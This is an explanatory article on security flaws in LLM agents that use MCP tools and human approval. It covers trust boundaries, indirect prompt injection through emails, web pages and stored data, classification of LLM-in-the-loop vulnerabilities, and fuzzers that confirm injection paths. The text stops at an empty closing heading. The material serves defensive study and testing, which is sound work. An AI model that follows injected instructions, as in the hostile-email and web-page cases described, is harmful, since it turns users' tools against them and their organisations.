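# Security flaws in LLM systems that use tools and human review: how they are diagnosed and repaired

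## How an LLM application passes text to tools and people

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Products built on LLMs can search a mailbox, change a database or run code because developers connect the model to ordinary software that acts on the text it produces. Many products also ask a person to approve an action before it happens. Text passes between outsiders, the model, the software and the person, and a missing check whenever it passes from one to another can create a security flaw. For example, an outsider's email might determine which database query runs, or a person might approve a message without seeing where it is going.

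*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) traces current LLM tool use to 2023, when structured function calling let a model request an outside service in a consistent, machine-readable format. ChatGPT plugins and frameworks such as LangChain appeared around the same time, but developers still had to write a separate adapter for every service and manage its credentials by hand. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides one common interface, and a program that offers tools through it is called an MCP server. When MCP's maintainers (2026) released the 28 July 2026 version, they reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits.

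### A normal request, step by step

A hypothetical assistant at a firm that sells office furniture reads the firm's email, queries its sales database, and asks its user, an account manager, for approval before sending anything. A customer has written to ask what it ordered last quarter, so the account manager asks the assistant to find the figures and draft a reply.

The assistant is an agent, meaning an LLM run in a loop that chooses actions and reads their results. Software called the orchestration layer carries out these actions by turning the model's output into tool calls, then returns the results to the model. It begins by combining the developer's standing instructions, the account manager's request and a list of available tools into a text for the model. The list, which the orchestration layer requests from the MCP servers, gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and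 a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts.

The model's first output is a tool call, structured output that names a function and its arguments for other software to execute. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents a format in which each call contains an identifier, the tool's name and an input that fits the tool's schema. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model itself runs nothing, and in the flow described in OpenAI's *Function calling*, the application executes the call.

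Here the model first calls the mail tool to get the customer's latest message. The orchestration layer passes the arguments to the mail server, appends the returned message to the model's input, and runs the model again. The model then outputs a call to the database tool, containing a query in SQL, the standard database language, for that customer's orders between two dates. The database server runs the query and returns the rows, which the orchestration layer also appends. If the query had failed, the orchestration layer would have appended the error message instead, because MCP recommends that clients (the host's connections to servers) pass such errors to the model so that it can correct its call.

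The third call names the tool that sends email and gives a recipient, a subject and a body. The orchestration layer holds this call at the approval step, where a person must accept a proposed action before it runs. The account manager reads the draft on her screen and accepts it. The orchestration layer then passes the call to the mail server, which sends the message outside the firm.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not guarantee this last pause for human approval. Its *Tools* page (2026) says that there "should" always be a human able to deny a tool call, and that applications "should" show the tool's inputs to the user before calling the server. In standards documents, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement. Another MCP page does require the user's explicit consent, using "must", but adds that the protocol cannot enforce this principle. Each company that builds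 an assistant therefore designs its own approval step, and approval requests may differ greatly between two products that both comply with MCP.

An MCP server can also request confirmation itself. In the July 2026 version of the protocol, the server can answer a tool call with a request for input, and the client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, gave the example of a query that would delete data. The server supplies the wording of the question, so the account manager would be relying on the server to describe its own action accurately.

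### Who can write the text at each handover

A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, and the receiving side must check it. Data crosses several trust boundaries when the furniture firm's assistant handles a single request.

| Handover | Who can write or influence the text | What needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Request to model | The account manager, and the author of anything she pastes in | Whether she may use the tools that the request calls for |
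| Tool list to model | Whoever runs each MCP server | Whether the firm trusts that server and has reviewed its descriptions |
| Email to model | Anyone who knows the address | Which actions may follow from an outsider's text |
| Model's query to database | The model, and anyone whose text the model has taken in | Whether the query stays within the permitted data and operations |
| Database rows to model | Staff, and customers who filled in an order form | Whether the rows match the expected format, and who supplied any free text |
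| Draft to approval screen | The model, and anyone whose text the model has taken in | Whether the screen shows the whole action, recipients included |
| Accepted draft to mail server | The orchestration layer | Whether this is the message the account manager accepted |

The model produced the query from text that included the customer's email, so whoever wrote the email had some influence over the query. Developers can easily overlook this because the query comes from a component that the firm selected and pays for, and so may look as trustworthy as the firm's own code. The safe assumption is that a model's output deserves no more trust than the least trusted text that went into it.

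Separating servers gives only partial protection. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host (the product that contains the orchestration layer) keeps the full conversation, and a server should not be able to read it or see into other servers. A mail server cannot contact a database server directly, but its results still enter the model's text, where they can affect the next database query.

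Attackers can also use a less obvious route, the firm's own database. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications*, tested a shopping chatbot that added information from a product database to each customer's question. They assumed that the shop and its customers were honest and that the attacker altered only the database. In their tests for toxic content, 78% to 100% of the answers contained what the attacker wanted, depending on the model and the variant of the attack. None of the answers did without an attack. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the percentages don't show how vulnerable the models of 2026 are. The test does show that altering stored text can change the answers users see, even if nobody tampers with the application or the model.

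Tool descriptions need similar care. Reviewing them once is not enough, because a server's list of tools may change after the firm connects to it. Under MCP, clients must treat a tool's annotations (the server's optional statements about how the tool behaves) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. If an orchestration layer skipped approval because an annotation described a tool as read-only, the server would control whether its own tool needed approval.

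The Model Context Protocol (MCP) places most of its mandatory requirements on servers, which must validate tool inputs, apply access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. It only recommends that clients take corresponding precautions, such as validating results before they reach the model. If the assistant stores a draft and later refers to it by number, MCP also recommends that the server verify the caller's authorisation each time it receives the number, because the number only identifies the draft.

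### Why the model cannot keep instructions apart from data

The simplest solution would be for the model to treat the customer's email only as information and ignore any instructions in it. Models often do this, but developers cannot rely on it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains why. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published the essay in December 2025 because he kept meeting security professionals who assumed that a familiar fix would work.

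The fix comes from databases. In an SQL injection attack, an outsider enters database commands into a field on a web page, and a vulnerable program pastes them into a query. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the query and the outsider's value to the database separately, and the database never treats the value as a command.

An LLM has no such separate slot. The developer's instructions, the account manager's request, the email and the database rows reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can lower the chance that the model follows an instruction in the email by putting labels around the email or by training the model to give the developer's instructions priority. But the labels are also tokens in the sequence, and no mechanism inside the model enforces them. Blocking known attack phrases also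 works poorly, because an attacker can reword an instruction in many ways.

David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent these attacks as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. This is a judgement about current models, and he offers no proof. He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The term comes from the confused deputy, an older class of flaw in which an outsider gets a privileged program to use its privileges for them.

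Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker enters the text into the product, and indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result, so the attacker doesn't need access to the product. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems. Bing Chat could read the web page open in a user's browser, and they found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them. An attacker can also email the text to an assistant that processes incoming mail. If that assistant can send mail too, Greshake and colleagues warned, the injected text could spread between inboxes like a computer worm. Their demonstrations showed that the attack was practical, but not how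 often it would succeed against a given product.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety rules. People often confuse the two, and a single attack can involve both. But an email can lead the assistant to look up the wrong customer's orders without making the model write anything offensive or dangerous. The harm depends on the tools. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

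### How analysts describe a flaw

Security analysts were tracing paths like these long before LLMs. They start from a source, which is input that an attacker controls, and follow it through the program's logic to a sink, the operation where data takes effect, such as running code, querying a database or rendering a page. A flaw exists if the attacker's data can reach the sink and do harm there because no adequate check stops it. In the furniture firm's assistant, the customer's email is a source and the database engine is a sink. The model is part of the logic between them, and it makes the analysis harder because analysts can't tell from the program's code what the model will write. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three-part chain to describe flaws that can be exploited only if an LLM takes some action.

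Analysts record what they find with the help of three public systems:

- A CVE record (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives a specific publicly disclosed flaw its own identifier and usually lists the affected versions.
- A CWE type (Common Weakness Enumeration) names the general kind of mistake, for example CWE-94 for code injection.
- A CVSS score (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10, with the highest band labelled critical.

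Ma and colleagues discuss CVE-2025-46725, a vulnerability in Langroid, a framework for building agents. An attacker could induce a Langroid agent to put a harmful expression in a field meant for calculations. Langroid then evaluated the expression, which could give the attacker control of the machine. The source was text that reached the agent, and the sink was the function that evaluated the expression. Langroid did not adequately restrict what that function would accept.

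The furniture firm's assistant could fail in a similar way at its database tool. If the tool accepts any query and its database account can read every customer's orders, a hostile email could lead the model to write a query for another customer's purchases, and the tool would run it. The tool or the database's permissions would have to limit whose orders a query can cover, because the account manager approves only outgoing messages and never sees the query.

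She does see the reply, and at that stage the firm depends on her attention. The draft is fluent and appears to answer her question. Greshake and colleagues expected the confident tone of LLM output to make people rely on it too much. She would have to compare the figures with the database herself to notice that some belong to a different customer. The screen may also leave out something she needs, such as a second recipient. Even a complete screen helps little if she has accepted forty correct drafts that morning and presses the button without reading the next one.

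## Deciding whether the model is part of the flaw

Much of the furniture firm's assistant is ordinary software, which can have flaws that don't involve the model. Suppose the mail server has a settings page without a password. Anyone who finds the page can read the firm's email, and a better model would not prevent this. A hostile email is different because its author gets nothing unless the model writes a query for another customer's orders. The two flaws therefore need different repairs, since a password on the settings page would not stop the model from writing that query.

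Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) propose classifying such flaws by whether exploiting them requires the model to act. If it does, they call the flaw an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability. If an attacker can exploit a flaw in LLM-related software without any action by the model, they call it an LLM-ecosystem vulnerability. A single agent framework can contain both kinds, so the type of product doesn't determine how a flaw is classified.

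### Applying the test

An action by the model can take any of three forms:

- The model generates an artifact, such as a piece of code or a database query, and other software runs it.
- The model decides on an action, such as which tool to call and with what arguments.
- Other software consumes the model's output unsafely, for example by inserting it into a web page without removing scripts.

These forms overlap. When an application runs code that the model wrote, the model has generated an artifact and the application has consumed its output unsafely. Any one form is enough to make the model part of the flaw. To test for this, an analyst can trace the attacker's data from source to sink and check whether it could still reach the sink if the model produced nothing.

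CVE-2024-11394 is an LLM-ecosystem vulnerability because the model isn't part of the flaw, even though the dangerous file is a model file. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face Transformers Trax Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2024) describes the flaw, which is in Transformers, a library for loading and running models. To load a model, the library deserializes a stored file, meaning it rebuilds data structures from the file. It didn't properly validate the file's contents, so a crafted file could run an attacker's code with the privileges of whoever loaded it. The attack works even if the model never produces any output.

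The model is part of CVE-2025-46725, a flaw in Langroid. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-46725*, an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, the harmful expression reaches the evaluation function through a query plan that Langroid's document-chat agent fills in. Without the model's output, the function would have no harmful expression to evaluate.

In other cases, the answer depends on how the software is deployed. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, describe an advisory in which an attacker's prompt influences the arguments of a tool call and the system forwards them to an interface that executes commands. They found the same path in a separate MCP deployment. If the model is the attacker's only way to reach such a tool, exploitation requires the model. But if the tool also accepts calls from the open network, the attacker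 can skip the model, and on a strict reading of the test the same defective code would be an LLM-ecosystem vulnerability.

The answer can also depend on when the flaw takes effect. Shifat and colleagues use a flaw in spacy-llm, a library that connects LLMs to a language-processing toolkit, as their example of a risk that passes through prompts and model output. The advisory describes template injection, in which software fills in a text template and executes commands hidden in it. If spacy-llm executes the commands while preparing the prompt, before the model receives anything, then the model is not part of the flaw under this test. An analyst has to read the code or reproduce the flaw to find out when the commands run.

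Public vulnerability records seldom help an analyst decide whether the model is part of the flaw. CVSS scores account for whether a person other than the attacker must act. Zero Day Initiative marked this as required for CVE-2024-11394 because the victim has to open a malicious file or visit a malicious page. CVSS has no equivalent entry for an action by a model. Shifat and colleagues examined 295 GitHub advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 and found no such field there either. The advisories list the affected package, its versions, the severity and the CWE type, but an analyst has to work out the model's role from the description.

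The CWE type doesn't show whether the model is part of the flaw either. The Langroid flaw is classified as code injection (CWE-94), but so would be a flaw that let an attacker submit code directly through a web form. Code injection was the most common type among the 295 advisories, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. Shifat and colleagues found no evidence of a new type of coding weakness specific to LLM systems.

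### What Ma and colleagues found in public records

Ma, Rong and colleagues used the test to build a dataset called LiLCVE. They started with 230 software components listed by Huntr, a platform that pays researchers for reporting flaws in AI software, and collected 2,888 vulnerability records for them. The components range from deep-learning frameworks to more basic computing software, so many of the records had little to do with LLMs. Five annotators kept 116 records, or 4%, and classified 41 as LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities and 75 as LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities.

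The 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities fall into five categories:

| Category | What the application does with the model's output | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code | Runs code that the model wrote | 20 | 48.8% |
| Generated queries | Sends a query that the model wrote to a database | 7 | 17.1% |
| Tool actions | Carries out an action that the model chose | 7 | 17.1% |
| Output rendering | Displays the model's text, for example on a web page | 4 | 9.8% |
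| Output parsing | Converts the model's text into structured data | 3 | 7.3% |

Vanna, a library that uses charts to answer questions about data, had the most common kind of flaw (CVE-2024-5565). It had a model write Python code for a chart and then ran the code. An attacker could phrase a question so that the code also contained system commands. In CVE-2024-12909, a finance chatbot component distributed with the LlamaIndex framework passed the model's SQL directly to the database, so an attacker could dictate the query by talking to the chatbot.

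Injection and execution weaknesses make up 27 of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities (65.9%). This fits what Shifat and colleagues found in GitHub's advisories. Most of the coding mistakes are familiar, such as running a string without checking it.

The categories also reflect where researchers have looked. Generated code accounts for almost half of the set, but its share of all such flaws in real products may be different. Researchers who hope to be paid for a report have a reason to look for code execution, which is serious and fairly easy to demonstrate. An agent that sends a message to the wrong customer may be harder to present as a defect in a specific version of a package.

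### How severe the flaws are

Of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, 21 (51.2%) are rated critical. With so few cases, this percentage is an imprecise estimate of the share of such flaws that are critical. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of cases. With p = 0.512 and n = 41, the margin is about 0.153, so the interval runs from about 36% to 67%.

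This calculation treats the 41 flaws as a random sample from a larger population, which they are not. It also leaves out the effects of choosing components from a bug bounty platform, annotators misjudging records, and flaws going unreported, so the real uncertainty is larger than the interval shows.

The ratings can also change with the scoring system. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the Langroid flaw as high under CVSS 4.0. Enginsight's *CVE-2025-46725*, from a security company's database, lists the same flaw as critical, with a score of 9.8 that the US standards agency NIST assigned under CVSS 3.1. Moving just one of the 21 critical flaws down to high would lower the critical share to 48.8%, which is no longer a majority.

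Ma, Rong and colleagues also claim that LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities are more severe than other flaws. In the abstract of their revised paper, they report 15.5% more critical vulnerabilities among them than among LLM-ecosystem flaws, and 30.3% more than among conventional software flaws. The abstract doesn't specify whether these are percentage-point or relative differences, and the body of that version gives different figures for the same comparisons.

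It seems more natural to read the 15.5 figure as percentage points, but that doesn't quite fit the counts. A gap of 15.5 points would put the critical share of the 75 LLM-ecosystem flaws at 35.7%, or 26.8 flaws. With 27 critical flaws, the gap would be 15.2 points. Missing scores or a rounding error might explain the mismatch.

Even if the figure is right, the comparison with LLM-ecosystem flaws is weak. For groups of 41 and 75, the 95% margin on a gap of this size is about ±19 points, so there may be no underlying difference. The 30.3-point gap from conventional software would be harder to attribute to chance if the comparison group is large, but it could come from the mix of flaws. Almost half of the LLM-in-the-loop cases let an attacker influence code that the application runs, and such flaws tend to get high CVSS scores whether or not a model wrote the code. A fairer test would compare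 code-execution flaws that need a model with those that don't.

### How the definition changes the count

The first version of the paper, from May 2026, drew on the same 2,888 records but reported 205 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, five times as many. Ma, Rong and colleagues had defined the term by the model's role in the attack rather than by whether the model had to act. The model could be the source of the attack, an actuator that passed it on or carried it out, or the target.

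The target role explains much of the difference. It was the most common role, and the source role was the least common. A model can be a target without doing anything, such as when an attacker overloads the server that runs it or tampers with the file that stores it. In the first version, unsafe deserialization, the weakness behind CVE-2024-11394, was the second most common CWE type with 19 cases, after code injection with 31. Another 10 cases involved uncontrolled resource consumption. Many flaws of these types need no output from a model.

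The first version labeled 205 flaws as LLM-in-the-loop and the revised version labels only 41, so at least 164 of the original cases lost the label. At least 89 of those are missing from the revised dataset, which contains only 116 flaws in total. The share of LLM-in-the-loop flaws that are critical rose from 23.4% to 51.2%. The revised version supports calling these flaws rare, whereas someone who cited the first version could have described them as fairly numerous.

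The revised definition is more useful for diagnosis. If a flaw meets it, the attack passes through the model's output, so a check between that output and the sink could stop it. Knowing that a model was the target doesn't narrow the search in the same way. A company that wants to list everything that could go wrong with its LLM software still needs the broader set, because a crafted model file can compromise a machine as thoroughly as a harmful expression can.

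### What earlier datasets counted

Earlier researchers mostly catalogued flaws by the software they were in. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, built a dataset called LLMSCBench from 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and applications. They read each application's list of required libraries, then traced those libraries' own dependencies, for a total of 8,862 libraries. They searched public vulnerability databases for these libraries and found 1,229 CVE records, 207 of them critical.

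The method shows which known flaws an LLM application may inherit. About 49% of the applications depended on at least one library with a known vulnerability. But the method also includes libraries unrelated to language models, such as Pillow, which processes images and had the most critical vulnerabilities, at 36. According to Ma, Rong and colleagues, only 11 of the 1,229 flaws in LLMSCBench (0.9%) need a model to act. The LLM supply chain has more than a thousand vulnerabilities, but that total is almost no help in estimating how often attackers can exploit a model's output.

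Two other works have similar limits for this purpose. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) covers 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects and groups them by layer, the part of the system where the flaw lies, with 50.3% in the application layer and 42.7% in the model layer. These percentages don't separate flaws that need a model from flaws that don't, because the application layer could contain both the Langroid flaw and an agent framework's web interface without a password. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) analyses 180 vulnerabilities and the dependencies among 13,486 packages. It can help a developer judge how far a flaw might spread from one package to others, but not whether a model has to act.

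Shifat and colleagues also began with packages, but they came closer to the question of whether the model is part of the flaw. They called a package LLM-associated if it would lose its purpose without LLM support. vLLM, a program for running models, fits that definition, so every flaw in it counts, even the deserialization of untrusted data. They then looked at how attacks worked. Two annotators independently labelled 100 randomly chosen advisories using the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risk categories from the security organisation OWASP. Their agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

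The label "supply chain" applied to 44 of the 100 advisories. "Excessive agency", meaning a model has too much autonomy or too many permissions, applied to 20, "prompt injection" to 18 and "improper output handling" to 12. An advisory could have several labels, and the last three often occurred together. Subtracting the overlaps that Shifat and colleagues report leaves about 29 advisories with at least one of those three.

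That is the closest independent comparison available for LiLCVE, where 41 of the 116 retained flaws, or 35%, need the model to act. The similarity is mildly reassuring but may be partly a coincidence, because the two teams used different records and an OWASP label doesn't mean a flaw can't be exploited without the model. For example, a tool with too many permissions might be labeled "excessive agency" even if an attacker could also call it directly.

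### What falls outside the definition

The test covers only the model's part in an attack, not what people do. CVE-2024-11394 works only if someone opens a malicious file or page, but that doesn't affect its classification. Human approval doesn't affect classification either. Suppose a hostile email leads the furniture firm's assistant to add a second recipient to a reply, and the account manager approves the reply. The flaw is LLM-in-the-loop because the model had to produce the tool call. It would have the same label if the screen had hidden the second recipient, if the account manager had overlooked it, or if the product had no approval step. These cases need different repairs, and the counts in LiLCVE can't show how common each one is.

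The test also excludes accidents, because it concerns what an attacker needs to exploit a flaw. If the assistant misunderstood a request and deleted a year of orders with no outside influence, the firm would have a serious problem but not an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability. The same missing limit on the database tool could allow both the accident and an attack.

LiLCVE also depends on someone having created a public record, which is not guaranteed. Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, reported CVE-2024-11394 to the vendor on 13 September 2024. The vendor rejected the report a month later. Zero Day Initiative published the flaw anyway on 19 November, and the only protection it could suggest was to restrict use of the software. If Zero Day Initiative had accepted the vendor's decision, the flaw might never have appeared in a public database.

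Complete applications often have no comparable record. When Ma, Quan and colleagues studied problems in applications, models and datasets, they found no standard database like the one for libraries, so they searched discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub for terms such as "privacy" and "misuse". They read the 4,407 results and found that 393 (8.9%) described real problems. Fifty of these concerned applications, and four of those involved prompt injection or manipulation. In one privacy case, a new user of Hugging Face's chat application found four of other people's conversations in their account.

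Those discussions were public, but an assistant that a firm builds for its own staff has no outside users to report a flaw. The firm also has little reason to request a CVE identifier for software that nobody else runs. If a tester found that the furniture firm's assistant would look up any customer's orders on an outsider's instructions, the firm could fix its database tool the same day, and the flaw would never enter a dataset like LiLCVE.

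## Finding unsafe paths from model output to tools

Public records rarely cover software that a firm builds for its own staff, so the furniture firm would have to search its assistant for flaws itself. It could use taint analysis, which follows untrusted data through the code, or fuzzing, which runs the code on many generated inputs. Both methods long predate LLMs, but they need changes when a model sits between the attacker's text and the tool.

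### Taint analysis and fuzzing

Suppose the firm adds a tool that reads quotations from a shared folder, called the workspace. The tool takes one argument, a file path, which its description calls "a file within the workspace".

A taint analyser marks the argument as tainted, meaning that an attacker may control it. If the code joins the argument to a folder name, the result is tainted too, and the mark follows the data from function to function. The analyser raises an alert when tainted data reaches a sink (here, the function that opens files) without passing through a sanitiser, which is code that makes the data safe for that sink. A suitable sanitiser would work out where the path leads and reject any location outside the shared folder.

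Most taint analysis is static, so it doesn't run the program and can cover thousands of projects. But someone has to list the sources, sinks and sanitisers beforehand. The analyser misses flaws at unlisted sinks and raises false alarms when it doesn't recognise a sanitiser. An alert also doesn't prove that an attacker can use the path.

A fuzzer starts from a few example inputs, called seeds, and repeatedly changes them. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches and keep the inputs that reach new parts. The fuzzer needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether something went wrong in each run. The traditional oracle is a crash, which works well for memory errors but badly for the quotation tool.

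### What changes when a model is in the path

Taint analysis can't trace data through the model. When a model reads a customer's email and produces a tool call, no line of code connects a sentence in the email to an argument in the call. Analysts can work around this by marking every argument that the model supplies as tainted and tracing the data from there. This doesn't show whether an attacker could get the model to supply a harmful value.

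A fuzzer can call the tool directly, or it can send requests to the agent and let the agent call the tool. Going through the agent is closer to a real attack but slower and less predictable, because the agent may pick a different tool or change the argument. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) saw one agent replace an abnormal project identifier with an ordinary number and another neutralise special characters in a file path. Neither change was a dependable defence, since both agents passed the test value on intact after further attempts.

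### Confirming a path with a live agent

The 2025 fuzzer AgentFuzz steered an agent's model towards sinks in the agent's own code. VIPER-MCP later applied a similar idea to MCP servers and combined it with taint analysis.

Its first stage treats tool arguments as sources and searches for three kinds of flaw. In command injection, an argument becomes part of a system command. In path traversal, it leads to a file outside the permitted folder. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), it makes the server contact an address the attacker chose, possibly inside the firm's network. Sun and colleagues listed 93 sink functions for JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 for Python. An ordinary alert gives only a file and position, so a second pass finds the smallest function around that position and identifies the tool it belongs to.

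In the second stage, an LLM writes requests aimed at that tool and a real agent processes them. Monitoring code around the sinks records each call and its arguments, so the evidence doesn't depend on the agent's own account. Another LLM scores whether the agent chose the right tool and how far the test value travelled, and VIPER-MCP uses the scores to revise the request.

Sun and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on 39,884 repositories and reported 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which have CVE identifiers. They counted a flaw only if the agent called the intended tool, the test value reached the sink and the operation had a visible effect. The results can't be used to estimate how common such flaws are, because VIPER-MCP covers only three types and can't test a server that depends on an outside service unavailable during the scan.

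In an accuracy test, VIPER-MCP found flaws in 120 of 130 servers with known flaws and raised no false alarms on 130 servers that two experts had judged free of them. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n when there are no errors in n cases.

The miss rate of 7.7% (10 of 130 vulnerable servers) is artificially low because VIPER-MCP itself had discovered the flaws in 67 of the servers. Sun and colleagues attribute the ten misses to types of flaw that VIPER-MCP doesn't model, such as SQL injection and code injection. Its own discoveries are all of types that it does model, so the misses must come from the 63 servers whose flaws were already public, a miss rate of about 16%. The unmodeled types matter especially for LLM applications because most of the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities in LiLCVE involve generated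 code or queries.

### Flaws that span several tools

VIPER-MCP looks for a dangerous path inside one tool. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) studies paths that only exist when an agent uses several tools in sequence. In the paper's example, a user asks for a patch to fix a bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each tool works as intended, but whoever wrote the file can now run code on the user's machine.

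The attacker's text can also remain in storage between two calls. At the furniture firm, a customer might type text into an order form, and weeks later the assistant might read that text from the database and use it as a file name. A tester who examined only the database tool would see it return the row correctly and miss the flaw.

ChainFuzzer first finds tools whose arguments can reach a dangerous function, called the sink, then works backwards to find other tools that could supply those arguments. One tool may pass its output to the next directly or through a stored file or database record. ChainFuzzer then writes a request meant to make the agent follow this chain of tools, compares the agent's actual calls with the intended ones, and revises the request if they differ. These revisions raised the share of chains that the agent could complete from 27.05% to 95.45%. Finally, ChainFuzzer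 sends a test value along the chain and checks its effect at the sink.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total. They extracted 2,388 candidate chains and confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the applications. Of these flaws, 302 (83%) needed more than one tool. In a sample they checked by hand, 91.50% of the candidate chains were correct. This figure doesn't measure how many of the 365 flaws are genuine.

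The 365 flaws also can't be compared with VIPER-MCP's 106, because Sun and colleagues exclude tools whose purpose is to run commands, and the patch example ends in such a tool. Several chains may end at the same sink, so one repair could remove more than one of the 302. The chain still helps a developer because it shows where the untrusted text came in. A tool meant to run code can't reject all code, so the download may be a better place for a check.

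### Checking a tool against its own description

Both systems begin with a list of dangerous functions. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) instead begins with the tool descriptions that MCP servers already provide to models. These descriptions often contain security requirements that the tools' schemas lack.

The quotation tool's schema, for example, specifies only that the argument is text. The description adds that the file is within the workspace, which implies that the tool should never open a file anywhere else. Suppose a fuzzer supplies a path to a password file elsewhere on the server, and the tool doesn't check the location. The tool returns the file's contents in the usual format. Nothing has crashed, so a crash-based oracle records a normal run. More inputs wouldn't help, because the oracle would record every successful theft as normal.

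ToFu's oracle depends on which file the tool opened. Monitoring code records the path at the moment when the tool tries to open it. ToFu then resolves both this path and the workspace folder to their actual locations, following any links on the way. If *p* is the resolved path and *W* the resolved workspace folder, the rule is:

violation = 1 if *p* lies outside *W*, and 0 otherwise.

ToFu compares the locations that paths refer to, so disguising a path by writing it differently makes no difference. The description establishes only that the rule applies, so the tester has to specify the workspace folder in the configuration.

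ToFu has 74 such checks, which Ananto and colleagues call sanitizers even though they detect bad values and don't clean them. Each check specifies the arguments it applies to, the kinds of test value to generate, the behaviour it expects and the evidence it needs. ToFu uses them as follows:

1. It collects the tool's name, description and argument schema.
2. An LLM selects checks that fit the arguments, three per tool on average, and states how the tool should respond to a bad value. The tool may have to reject it, may return a harmless result such as an empty list, or may be meant to accept it.
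3. The LLM writes about eleven seeds that mostly fit the schema. A malformed call might fail before it reached the tool's own code.
4. A fuzzer varies the values for 60 seconds per tool, and fixed rules assess each run.

The LLM plays no part in assessing the runs, and only 27 of the 74 checks depend on its selection. Of the rest, 11 always run, 35 run whenever the relevant evidence appears, and one never runs.

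For servers written in Python, ToFu can record file, network and process operations as they happen. It can't do this for JavaScript servers, so it reports a violation there when an input breaks the rule and the tool doesn't reject it. A tool that takes screenshots of web pages failed in this way. Its server checked only that the argument was a valid address, not that the address belonged to a web page, so it accepted the address of a file on its own disk and returned a picture of the file's contents.

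This second oracle is weaker because a tool might discard the dangerous part of a value and then succeed harmlessly. ToFu reported 508 candidate bugs. For 326 of them, it directly observed a dangerous operation or an unescaped value in the output. It reported the other 182 because a tool accepted an input that it should have refused.

#### What ToFu found

Ananto and colleagues started from 13,875 records of MCP projects. After they removed duplicates, unpopular projects and projects in other languages, 1,404 repositories with at least one tool remained. They could build and call 417 of these, and 273 had at least one tool that ran successfully. Those 273 servers contain the 3,405 tools reported in the paper's abstract, but ToFu executed only about 1,500 of them in each of three repeat runs. The 343 tools with verified bugs are therefore 10% of the sample, but probably closer to a quarter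 of the tools ToFu could test.

Ananto and colleagues manually rejected 103 of the 508 candidates (20%) as not vulnerable and removed 152 duplicates. The remaining 253 bugs were on 118 of the 273 servers (43%).

| Type of bug | What the tool fails to prevent | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | Returning dangerous input text without neutralising it | 115 |
| Path traversal | Using files outside the permitted folder | 64 |
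| Log injection | Letting input text forge entries in a log | 58 |
| SSRF | Contacting addresses that should be off limits | 7 |
| Data exfiltration | Reading sensitive data and then sending it out | 5 |
| Command injection | Letting an argument add to a system command | 3 |
| Leftover temporary file | Leaving data behind after a call | 1 |

Reflected output and log injection make up 173 of the 253 bugs (68%). Both are real mistakes, but their harm depends on other software. Reflected text can run as a script only if a browser renders it, for example, and many agents never pass a tool's output to a browser. The 43% figure thus shows how often servers break some security rule, and says much less about how often an attacker could do serious damage. The 64 path traversal bugs are better evidence for the main idea. When Ananto and colleagues switched off the LLM's selection of checks, path traversal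 reports fell from about 100 to none. (These counts are from before the manual review.)

The LLM's choice of checks also causes some misses. A run with every check enabled found 13 real bugs that the normal system had missed. Five were in one WordPress server written in JavaScript, for which the LLM had chosen a check that works only for Python. But enabling every check more than doubled the number of reports, and over 90% of the reports on newly flagged tools were false.

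A single run also misses some candidates. The three repeat runs reported 436, 428 and 427 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three. Of the 253 verified bugs, 22 emerged only in longer sessions, which covered just 34 servers. The tests also need careful isolation, because one server deleted files outside its workspace during fuzzing and another closed terminal sessions it hadn't opened.

### How far MCP scanners disagree

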